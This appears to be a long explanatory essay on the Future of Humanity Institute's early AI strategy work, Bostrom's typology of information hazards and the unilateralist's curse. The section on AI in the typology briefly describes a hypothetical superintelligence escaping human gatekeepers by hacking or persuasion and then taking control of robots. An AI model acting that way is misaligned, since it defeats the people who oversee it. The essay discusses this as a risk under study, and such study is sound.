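# Information hazards and the Future of Humanity Institute's early work on AI strategy

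## The institute and its turn to artificial intelligence

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about the human future, above all how humanity might come to ruin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Its members were among the first academics to ask how the world should handle the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom also developed the theory of the information hazard, the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. These two lines of work are in tension, because if knowledge about AI can itself do damage, people who study the dangers of AI have to decide what to say and to whom. FHI wrote mostly for scholars, though it is not clear how much caution had to do with that.

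### A small institute with a wide brief

Bostrom had come to Oxford by 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow, with degrees in subjects including philosophy, mathematics and computational neuroscience. He was a transhumanist, part of a loose movement that hopes to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. By 2001 he was already writing about technologies that might wreck that future. The money for an institute came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist who thought this century would be decisive. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, to set up what became the Oxford Martin School. A small part went to Bostrom. Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a journalist's book that draws on interviews with the institute's members, reports that the first grant was enough to fund a few people for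 three years.

The institute stayed small for a long time. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, joined the institute in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. In September 2011, users of the web forum LessWrong compared FHI with the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the same risks from AI. The comparison began with Kaj_Sotala's post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011). In a comment on it, David Althaus cited budget figures from FHI's own report of £203,665 for its first year and £263,113 for its second. Althaus still counted only three regular researchers in 2011, including Bostrom. At its peak, just before the Covid pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

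The institute's early work was mainly about human enhancement. Its first major project, ENHANCE, was funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics and social effects of improving human abilities. The Oxford researchers worked on cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as thinking and memory. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers. In a comment quoted by Kaj_Sotala, Bostrom wrote that because the institute lacked unrestricted funds, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this forced the staff to do some work that was less relevant to its mission.

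The institute was also interested in catastrophic risks from early on. In 2008 Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on subjects including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. AI was one of several topics at the institute's conference on such risks that year.

### From a chapter to a book

By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. According to Sandberg, this was because its likely effect over the coming years looked minor next to catastrophic risks and AI, and because the academic debate about it had largely settled into fixed positions. Bostrom had written about AI well before the institute existed, estimating in a 1997 paper that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. But AI was not yet a core part of FHI's research, and most mainstream thinkers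 did not believe the field was moving fast.

The institute turned to AI through a book that Bostrom began in 2009. He started with existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing because the risks from machines that could improve themselves were a much bigger subject than he had expected. Eventually they became the subject of the whole book. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts, and those discussions led to several research papers. Bostrom published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, and it became a bestseller.

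The institute as a whole began to make AI a main subject around January 2011, when it held its Winter Intelligence Conference. The conference programme describes Bostrom's manuscript as a book on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design might very quickly surpass human ability. Sandberg calls this the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, though the programme was broader than that. Friday 14 January was devoted to a symposium on a philosopher's book about the unity of consciousness, and Saturday covered unusual concepts of intelligence, including collective, emotional and artificial intelligence.

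FHI, which had only a handful of staff, devoted Sunday to machine intelligence. Bostrom, who was warning about superintelligent machines, spoke on "the control problem", which is how the makers of such a machine could keep it doing what they want. In the next hour Demis Hassabis, who was setting out to build such machines, spoke about combining neuroscience and machine learning to create artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad competence of a human mind. The programme lists Hassabis under University College London, but Sandberg, in a photograph caption, places him at "the newly founded DeepMind", which grew into one of the leading AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute closed the day by explaining why it is not simple to make an AI friendly to people.

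On Monday, participants in a workshop at the Ashmolean Museum discussed part of Bostrom's manuscript. They had to read about 125 pages beforehand, and worked through them in four sessions called Leadup, Powers, Dynamics and Default Outcomes. The draft went to a limited group, while the institute put videos of the conference talks online. Nothing in the programme suggests that caution was the reason for this difference. Authors commonly show unfinished work to a few colleagues first, and Bostrom published the finished book three years later.

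The organisers also polled the Sunday audience about machines that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The median estimate was 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine and 2050 for a 50% chance. Overall, respondents rated industry, academia and the military or government about equally likely to build it first. Many gave high probabilities to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" consequences.

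Sandberg and Bostrom, both members of the institute, advise readers to take these results with a large grain of salt. That seems right, since the sample was only 35 people, all of whom had chosen to spend a January weekend on the subject. They also remark in passing, in what was a public technical report in 2011, that if a breakthrough in industry or academia looked strategically important, states would presumably soon turn it into a project under their own control. This remark matters more here than the numbers because it is close to the thought that later made people nervous about publicity for AI.

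The conference was still a scholarly affair, and FHI's small size alone does not explain why. The Singularity Institute, which several commenters on Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post believed to be the poorer of the two, ran a regular Singularity Summit for a general audience. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, put attendance at one summit at close to a thousand. The commenter Joshua Fox suggested that Oxford gave FHI prestige but also kept it on a more conservative path, and did not mention caution about information.

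Stuart Armstrong joined the institute in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to work on technical AI safety, the problem of designing powerful systems that do not act against their makers' intentions. Armstrong had already written a technical report for the institute in 2010 on making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world, as one way to keep it under control. More conferences followed, including one on the impacts of general AI in December 2012 and one on the philosophy and theory of AI in September 2013.

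### What a warning might do

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent tyranny over billions of people would count as an existential catastrophe under the second half of this definition, even if nobody died.

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom and his colleagues considered superintelligence an existential risk because great intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and people might be unable to correct a far more capable machine whose goals differed from theirs.

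AI strategy is the study of what governments, developers and others should do so that the arrival of very powerful AI goes well. Even if engineers solved the problem of controlling such AI, the outcome could still be bad, for instance if the wrong people used it or if nobody applied the solution. Most people now call the field AI governance, and under that name FHI gave it its own programme in 2017, led by Allan Dafoe.

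One of the oldest concerns in AI strategy is an AI race, a competition between developers or states to build advanced AI first, in which each is tempted to spend less time on safety. Suppose two laboratories each need a year to test a new system properly. Each expects that if it takes the year, the other will skip the tests and win. Both therefore skip the tests, even though each would prefer that they both run them.

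A true warning about AI, meant to make people careful and prevent such a race, could instead speed it up and make the result more dangerous. A minister or chief executive who learns that AI could determine who holds power may hurry to build it before a rival does.

The opposite worry is that people who have never heard of a danger do nothing about it. Which worry should weigh more depends on who is listening and what they already believe. In 2011 few people in power thought about superintelligence at all, so a warning could have changed a great deal, for better or worse.

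### Three kinds of restraint

Someone who fears the effects of a warning can hold back in several ways, and calling them all "restraint" tends to obscure their differences. Three of these ways need separate names, and an invented example may help explain each.

A researcher withholds a finding if, for example, she discovers a shortcut that would let a small company train a dangerous system cheaply and tells nobody about it.

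Another researcher concludes that two governments are misreading each other's AI programmes. He tells only one government's science adviser, in person, instead of publishing his conclusion.

In the third case, a philosopher sets out everything she knows about the dangers of AI in a journal that any minister could read, but she does not campaign. She never writes a newspaper column, organises a petition or asks for a law.

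Withholding a finding, briefing officials privately and not campaigning are separate practices, and none implies the others. A philosopher can refrain from campaigning without hiding any findings, and someone who meets a science adviser privately may be lobbying hard. The practices also leave different evidence. A withheld finding leaves no written record, so the absence of records doesn't show whether anything was withheld. A private briefing may leave a date and the name of a ministry. It is easy to see that a scholar has not campaigned but hard to establish why, since most academics never campaign about anything, whatever they think about information hazards.

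### The question and the evidence

The question, then, is whether caution about information explains why the institute wrote for scholars and did not campaign, and what that choice cost.

Three statements do not fit the idea that the institute kept quiet about AI on principle, though all of them came after *Superintelligence* and so are weak evidence about the mood of 2011. Sandberg describes an ethos of reaching out to the public, policymakers and entrepreneurs, and of "a form of advocacy" once the researchers had an important insight. The University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*, a 2015 item on its website, calls spreading that word an important aim of the institute. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity*, also from 2015, Dewey was glad to see research of a kind that FHI and its backers had been "pushing for so hard",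 though more research is a modest thing to push for.

The papers are the firmest evidence because they have dates and fixed texts, and anyone can check what they disclose. They rarely include an author's reason for choosing a journal over a newspaper.

Records of briefings are patchier. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's review of its first ten years, names the US State Department, the UK Cabinet Office and several leading AI companies among the bodies whose discussions FHI members had helped to inform, but does not record what the members told them. FHI posted lists of talks by its staff, which give dates, hosts and sometimes subjects. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a web chronology, leaves out policy advice because there was so much of it. It also notes that no full annual report could be found for 2011 to 2015, only a short overview of 2014. That gap covers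 most of the time Bostrom spent writing *Superintelligence* and the months when it made him famous.

Recollections are the most direct evidence of motive, but also the least reliable. Sandberg admits that the history is biased and incomplete. Ough interviewed members about events up to two decades old, and the founding story shows the problem. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. But Bostrom can no longer say which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013, so the anecdote survives only at second hand. Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, "The Doomsday Invention", which the institute announced on its website in 2015, was written closer to the events. Memories of why people did not do something are probably less reliable than memories of a dinner. A member who explains in 2024 why nobody campaigned in 2011 knows how AI has developed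 since, and may well give the reason that makes most sense in hindsight.

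## The 2011 paper on information hazards

Bostrom published his views on harmful knowledge while the institute was turning to AI, so we need not rely on anyone's memory of them. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as any risk of harm from spreading true information, even if the information has not spread yet. The definition excludes false information, such as a mistaken report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. It also excludes orders, such as a dictator shouting "Invade that country!", because the harm they do does not come from informing anyone.

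The definition is broad enough to cover both the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the result of a football match that someone plans to watch later, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether it should be kept secret. The term became better known than the paper, and Convergence Analysis later observed in *What are information hazards?* that many people who refer to the concept have not read the original and that some misuse it.

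Bostrom had written nearly all of *Information Hazards* by 2009, two years before it was published. His draft from that year contains the same list of hazards and the same conclusions, so he already had a full vocabulary for harmful knowledge when he started on *Superintelligence*. The draft opens with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", which he dropped from the journal version. It also gives FHI as his affiliation, while the published byline names only the philosophy faculty and the Oxford Martin School. He thanks his colleague Sandberg for comments in both versions, and another colleague, Armstrong, in the published one.

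### Six ways to pass on a danger

Bostrom classifies hazards twice, by how the information travels and by what harm it does. He distinguishes six "modes" of transfer.

| Mode | Where the risk comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | The thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb |
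| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one already known | A public debate about viral attacks, which suggests viruses to an enemy |
| Template hazard | A model that others can copy | A firm's way of organising itself, which a competitor imitates |
| Signaling hazard | What a statement or action reveals about the person behind it | Work on a subject that attracts crackpots, which makes a serious scholar look like one |
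| Evocation hazard | The manner of presentation | A vivid description that stirs feelings a dry one would not |

People who write about AI strategy seldom have blueprints to leak, so idea hazards and attention hazards concern them most. An idea can be hazardous even without the details, because a capable developer can often work those out alone. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. For example, once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, others know that the attempt can succeed.

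The attention hazard is less obvious because it applies to ideas that are already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and does not know which would work best. Experts who publicly discuss their country's worst weaknesses narrow his search, and better analysis helps him more. A commenter on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a post on a web forum for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of Al-Qaeda, which began exploring bioterrorism after learning that the United States was worried about it.

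In the same passage Bostrom admits that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, because a person who has a good idea will want to share it, and sharing it may create a hazard. He then says that "one likes to believe" such research reduces risk on balance. He gives no argument for that belief, which is striking because he directed an institute that studied existential risk.

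One signaling hazard Bostrom describes occurs when a subject attracts crackpots. Individual scholars may lose their reputations unfairly, and society may lose good research because the most able people stay away. Some of those who do take up the subject protect themselves with needless formalism or expensive equipment, which crackpots find harder to imitate. Superintelligence was plausibly such a subject in 2011, so a philosopher who put his views on it into a dry journal article might have been protecting his reputation. In Bostrom's terms, that would be a response to an information hazard, but one unrelated to fear of an AI race.

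### Harms that bear on AI strategy

The second classification groups hazards by their effects. The harms may come through adversaries, through damage to markets and social organisation, through irrationality and error, through the loss of valuable states of mind, through computer systems, or through technological and economic development. Many entries, such as the spoiler hazard, have little to do with AI strategy, but four are relevant to it.

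An *enemy hazard* exists when an enemy or potential enemy could obtain information that makes it stronger and so more threatening. A country's own weapons research can create this hazard, because spies may steal the designs.

A *competitiveness hazard* is similar but requires no hostility. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more.

A *norm hazard* arises when information upsets expectations that a useful practice depends on. In a society with little corruption, honest people do well because they can trust others to be honest. If they learn that many others cheat, honesty starts to look foolish and more of them cheat. AI laboratories could be in the same position if each tests its systems carefully because it believes that the others do. True news that one of them has stopped could lead all the others to stop too.

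A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people new abilities that lead to harm, regardless of existing rivalries. Bostrom's main example is the physics behind the atomic bomb. Many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and some of the early work on quantum and particle physics had no military purpose. He also applies the idea to ordinary progress, such as medical advances that save infants but may contribute to overpopulation. He adds that a development can be well worth pursuing despite such a risk.

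Bostrom classifies the risk from a technology as an enemy or competitiveness hazard if the technology mainly strengthens a particular rival. He calls the risk a development hazard if the technology is likely to cause a severe accident or lends itself to abuse by many different people or states. Some technologies pose both kinds of risk.

An AI race combines several of the hazards listed in the paper, which has no separate entry for it. News about a rival's progress can make a developer hurry, weaken a shared habit of caution, and make a dangerous technology arrive sooner for everyone.

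### How a leader can lose by hurrying

Bostrom comes closest to describing the logic of a race when he discusses weapons research. He argues that a country with a large military lead can harm itself by extending that lead.

Bostrom starts with a country so far ahead in weapons technology that it faces little serious threat. More research would make it a little safer for now, but the size of its lead may affect how fast its secrets leak. Suppose weapons come in generations, and a country cannot keep more than about one generation secret from its rival. If the leader moves from generation five to generation eight, the rival soon moves from four to seven. The gap is still one generation, but both sides now have far more destructive weapons. On this reasoning, a country with overwhelming conventional forces might have been unwise to rush to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have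 built one.

The case for going slowly is stronger if weapons technology has a ceiling. Suppose generation ten is the best possible, and the rival always follows one generation behind. A leader at generation five stays ahead for sixty years if a new generation arrives every ten years, but for only twelve if one arrives every two, because the lead ends when the rival also reaches generation ten. Bostrom concludes that the leader might do best to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead at every point.

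Bostrom presents this as a possibility, not a general law. A country that is behind may need research to catch up, and a leader may hope to stay ahead by producing discoveries faster than they leak. The argument also works only if the leader can tell that it is well ahead and if a modest lead is enough to keep it safe. He does not apply the argument to AI, where a modest lead may not be enough. If the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control over everyone else, a leader with a close rival could not safely wait.

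### AI in the typology

Bostrom gives AI its own entry, the *artificial intelligence hazard*, among the risks from information technology. The threat comes mainly from a program's intelligence rather than the machinery it controls at the start. He contrasts it with a robot hazard, such as an autonomous vehicle that carries explosive missiles. A superintelligence that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers might still escape by hacking or by talking them into releasing it. It could then take control of robots or persuade people to act for it.

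Most of the danger from AI comes from what the machine does rather than from anyone learning a truth, so Bostrom says that such risks do not normally count as "information system hazards", though a computer virus that infected an AI would. He says AI fits the typology more generally as a development hazard. AI research may draw on neuroscience, cognitive science, probability theory and the physics of semiconductors, so progress in any of these fields could bring dangerous AI closer.

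In this public paper about the dangers of spreading knowledge, Bostrom writes that AI with better general reasoning than humans would pose an existential risk and could become extremely powerful. He does not discuss whether saying this might encourage someone to build such an AI.

### One sentence and three audiences

Bostrom's typology applies to the sentence "whoever builds superintelligence first may dominate the world" only if the sentence is true, because his definition excludes harm from false information. A race that began with a mistake could be just as dangerous. The sentence contains no data that anyone could use to build anything, but it can do harm by giving people an idea or by making them think harder about one they already have.

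The sentence would reach few readers in a philosophy journal, and many of them would already know the idea. Bostrom's bibliography includes discussions from as early as 1993 of machines that overtake humans. The idea hazard is therefore small. Each further article creates some attention hazard by making the idea a little more prominent, and analysts in defence ministries can read journals. An analyst who passed the sentence on to a hostile government would create an enemy hazard. The author also faces a signaling hazard if colleagues take the claim for science fiction.

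Telling even one minister about an idea poses a severe idea hazard, because the minister may control a large budget and may never have heard the idea. If the minister responds by starting a national AI programme, unfriendly countries face an enemy hazard and friendly ones a competitiveness hazard. Every country, including the minister's own, faces a development hazard, because a hurried programme might produce a system that nobody can control. Briefing the minister privately does not remove these risks and may add to them. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A leaked briefing could therefore attract more interest than the same words in a journal.

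Printing the sentence in a newspaper creates the widest attention hazard. It may add an evocation hazard if an editor places the sentence beside a picture of an armed robot. The norm hazard is also greatest here, because publicity changes what people believe about one another. Each government now knows that its rivals have read the sentence. A laboratory that was working slowly because it believed no competitor had reason to rush can no longer be confident of that. But the newspaper also reaches voters, engineers and officials who might demand precautions, a possible benefit that the typology does not include.

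So the classification can't be used to rank the three audiences, but it does show that a private conversation is not automatically the cautious choice. Someone who mainly feared a race between states would have good reason to avoid talking to ministers as well as newspapers.

### Why Bostrom stops short of a rule

Choosing between these audiences requires knowing how likely each harm is and what good the sentence might do. Bostrom says at the start that he will not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, though he adds that anyone would need to address these questions before reaching a considered view on policy. Another commenter on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* fairly describes Bostrom's paper as "much more a list of considerations than an attempt to weigh them up".

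Bostrom's advice is mild. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response". The benefits of information may be so large that, even allowing for the hazards, people put too little effort into finding and spreading it. He adds that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge. When a hazard does call for action, people can put less work into discovering or spreading the information without banning it. Sometimes a hazard arises because people know only part of the truth, and the remedy is to tell them the rest.

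Bostrom also suggests choosing a suitable format and context for some information. FHI did something similar when it presented its ideas about AI in scholarly papers. But Bostrom makes this suggestion about information that distracts people or feeds their biases, and does not connect it with AI or arms races, so it is weak evidence about why the institute wrote as it did.

Bostrom is wary of suppressing information, partly because it can backfire. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he calls "rather dull", which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also warns, drawing on the essay *The Weapon of Openness*, that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

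The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that openness makes a democracy stronger even if its enemies can read what it publishes. He confined the claim to long rivalries in peacetime and accepted some secrets, such as the positions of submarines. His argument is based on how people find and correct mistakes. In open science, an outsider with a new idea can win support elsewhere before challenging the people in charge, and critics can attack errors that powerful people want to protect. Inside a secret project, such disputes turn into political battles. Secrecy also hides waste and wrongdoing, and Kantrowitz thought that this corruption spreads through an organisation over time. A new organisation formed in an emergency may escape it for a while, which would explain why secrecy can work well in a war.

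Bostrom quotes Kantrowitz's remark that people with access to secrets gain status and power from it, and so naturally see publication as a threat to national security. He does not quote the preceding sentence, in which Kantrowitz concedes that researchers, himself included, start with strong biases in favour of openness. This weakens the passage as evidence against secrecy, since both groups have a stake in the question. Kantrowitz also named AI, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, as a field with possible military uses comparable in impact to nuclear weapons, and thought the world would need much more openness to live with such technologies.

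*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* points out that Kantrowitz's essay has few concrete examples, and that private companies often develop products in secret without the failures he predicts. A commenter on the review notes that the US National Security Agency and large defence contractors did not obviously get worse between the 1950s and the 1980s, despite decades of secret work. The commenter also credits the discretion of early nuclear scientists with helping the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, gain a decisive lead. The commenter favours disclosing information in whatever way most helps well-meaning people relative to dangerous ones, which often means publishing it but sometimes means telling only a chosen few.

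The dispute is about organisations that build technology, whereas FHI mostly wrote about technology. Kantrowitz's point about error still applies to a small group of strategists, because if they show their reasoning only to friends, fewer people can point out their mistakes.

Bostrom ends the paper with two opposing responses to information hazards and does not choose between them. Universities could give up their unquestioning commitment to truth and decide which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Since scholars tend to favour their own fields, outsiders would have to take part in these decisions. Alternatively, people could accept that some truths do harm but defend free inquiry anyway, because it has brought great benefits and attempts to control it are dangerous.

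Bostrom then draws an argument for free inquiry from his own typology. He writes that perhaps the strongest reason never to make exceptions to truthfulness is itself a norm hazard, because each convenient exception may weaken the habit of telling the truth. A reader who agreed with every entry in the list could therefore still decide to publish everything. So the paper shows that FHI's members had the concept of information hazards, but not that they acted on it in their work on AI.

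### The companion paper

Bostrom sets policy aside as beyond the scope of the paper. In a footnote he writes, "I hope to address some of these issues in a companion paper." The same footnote is in the 2009 draft, so the companion paper had been pending for two years when the journal published this one.

The sequel seems never to have appeared. It is not in the publication list in Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2025. That list includes even letters to journals and translations into Belarusian, so he is unlikely to have left out a major article by oversight. On his website, Bostrom dates the first version of *Information Hazards* to 2009 but does not mention a sequel. He may have written a draft and kept it private, but authors often promise papers that they never write, and nothing in either source suggests that he held one back out of caution.

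Bostrom later returned to parts of the question. With colleagues, he wrote a paper against acting alone on a risky judgement and another that included a formal result about information in AI races. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is what he called a preliminary analysis of how open AI developers should be. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) is about technologies that could devastate civilisation unless the world changed how it governs itself. Each of these papers deals with a narrower or different problem than the one he had put off. When FHI began to write seriously about AI, Bostrom, its director, had published a long list of ways true information can do harm, but no general rule for deciding when to withhold it.

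## The unilateralist's curse and the case for not acting alone

Bostrom's typology left open who should decide whether to release a dangerous idea. Suppose several well-meaning people discover the same idea but disagree about whether publishing it would do more good than harm. If each follows her own judgement, the idea gets out as soon as one of them favours publication, even if the others were right to hold back.

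Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. When several well-meaning parties can each carry out an act alone, and each may misjudge its value, one of them will tend to do it even if it is harmful. According to the Oxford Martin School, the draft circulated as an FHI working paper in January 2013, while Bostrom was still writing *Superintelligence*. A journal received the paper in November 2014 and published a revised version online in January 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

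### One optimist is enough

In the model, each of N people estimates an act's value to the common good. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero, and the act happens if at least one person acts.

An act with a true value of −1 does harm. If people's errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, each person has a 16% chance of overestimating it by more than 1 and going ahead. The probability that five people all hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the probability that at least one acts is 58%. With ten people it is 82%. In general it is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where N is the number of people, V is the true value and F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four people, but it is 49.9%.

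Nobody in this model is selfish, and the average estimate is right. But the highest estimate decides what happens, and it tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overrates an item wins it and pays too much.

The arithmetic also applies to advocacy. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives a hypothetical example of ten organisations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, each of which judges correctly 90% of the time whether a tricky intervention would help. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will back a harmful intervention.

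One historical case in the published paper resembles the problem of warning about AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in a few colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this private disclosure was enough to start Britain's atomic bomb project, without any publication. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

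### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

People can first share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and the parties may not know who the others are. If the act is releasing dangerous information, sharing the evidence may itself release that information.

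Without talking to anyone, a person can raise her own threshold for acting. Her decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the act is probably worth given that all the others decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for acts whose true values are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone should act on any estimate above zero. Two people should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four people for one above 1. Four people who follow this rule carry out an act worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acts on any estimate above zero. They still carry out an act worth +1 about 94% of the time. To do the calculation, people must know roughly how many others there are and how large the errors in their estimates tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could often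 do it.

The last remedy is to defer to the group when acting, whatever one privately believes. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". In a group of five, even letting only the tallest person decide would cut the risk of a mistaken action from 58% to 16%, the same as for one person alone. A majority vote would cut it to about 3%. People can also follow an existing law or custom, or imagine how a vote would go if they cannot hold one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They resumed under guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

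It is not obvious who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes people who chose never to acquire the ability, as well as the millions whom the act may affect. But outsiders cannot vote on whether to release a secret without being told it. In a footnote to the draft, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret.

### Where the argument is weak

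The curse also applies when any member of a group can block an action. If any one of five people can block an act worth +1, there is a 58% chance that somebody will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Under the principle of conformity, a lone objector therefore has the same reason to hesitate as a lone enthusiast, and anyone who cites the principle only in favour of caution overlooks its application to vetoes.

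The figures also assume that people's errors are independent. If five people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one carries out the act worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%. If all five make the same error, the chance is 16%, as for one person. Correlation makes the curse milder, but it also makes voting less effective as a remedy, because a vote does not correct a mistake that the voters share. Discussion can make shared mistakes more likely. In the model of *Rational Groupthink* (2014), people who see a colleague repeatedly choose the wrong action become more likely to choose it themselves, even though they reason correctly from what they see. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong recommended forming opinions separately and pooling them only for important decisions.

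An overly cautious group can also overrule a minority that is right. Suppose an act is worth +1, but all five members of a group underestimate it by 2 on average. Each then judges the act worthwhile only 16% of the time. If they act independently, the good act still happens 58% of the time, but if they vote, it happens 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote to the draft that the curse could offset a shared pessimism in this way, but think the situation may be rare.

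A case from biology suggests how such caution can go wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The researchers had withheld the sequence partly because of their claim about the antitoxins, which outsiders could have corrected sooner.

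The objection that has drawn most attention is that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in the draft that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". They replied that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, or that humanity may have been lucky. They also suggested that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. If that deference persists, lifting the curse alone could make things worse, which they compared to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

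The published version omits Galileo, the boot, and a section about how the principle might strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses who would otherwise fall out. It keeps the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that an imaginary vote might include the outsiders who would have wanted to know. This answer preserves the principle but weakens it, because a would-be leaker can often imagine voters who agree with him.

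Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, noticed the omissions and took the objection further. He argued that social punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would only hold them back more. He wanted people who oppose an act to argue from its specific harms. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, had similarly suggested that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the principle requires. Bostrom and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They thought that modern science, which rewards originality, might have little or no bias left against acting alone.

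Neither side measures how strong the pressure to conform is, so the dispute stays open. Hornbein's examples, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, are all people whose defiance turned out well, as one would expect if failures are easier to forget. He also names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing an accidental nuclear war in 1983. Sandberg records that FHI's seminar room was named after Petrov.

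Another commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* questioned the assumption that everyone wants the common good. Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would do harm. The commenter thought the argument worked better among effective altruists, because most of them had come together over similar ideas of the common good. That is reasonable, but people who share values and read the same authors probably share some errors too.

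In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong of FHI accepted the theory but observed that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for improbable disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged to all three groups.

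### What it would have meant for a warning about AI

Suppose FHI had considered a public campaign in 2011 to warn that machines might one day escape human control. Other organisations, journalists and AI researchers could have issued the same warning. It is less clear that one warning would have been enough to cause harm, since the Singularity Institute was already holding public summits on the subject and there was no visible rush by governments to build such machines. A warning from Oxford might have carried more weight, but its value would then have depended on who gave it, whereas in the model of the unilateralist's curse an action has the same value whoever takes it.

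FHI could also have learned little from other people's silence. Under the threshold rule, anyone who holds back counts as having considered the act and judged it harmful, but very few people in 2011 had thought about superintelligence.

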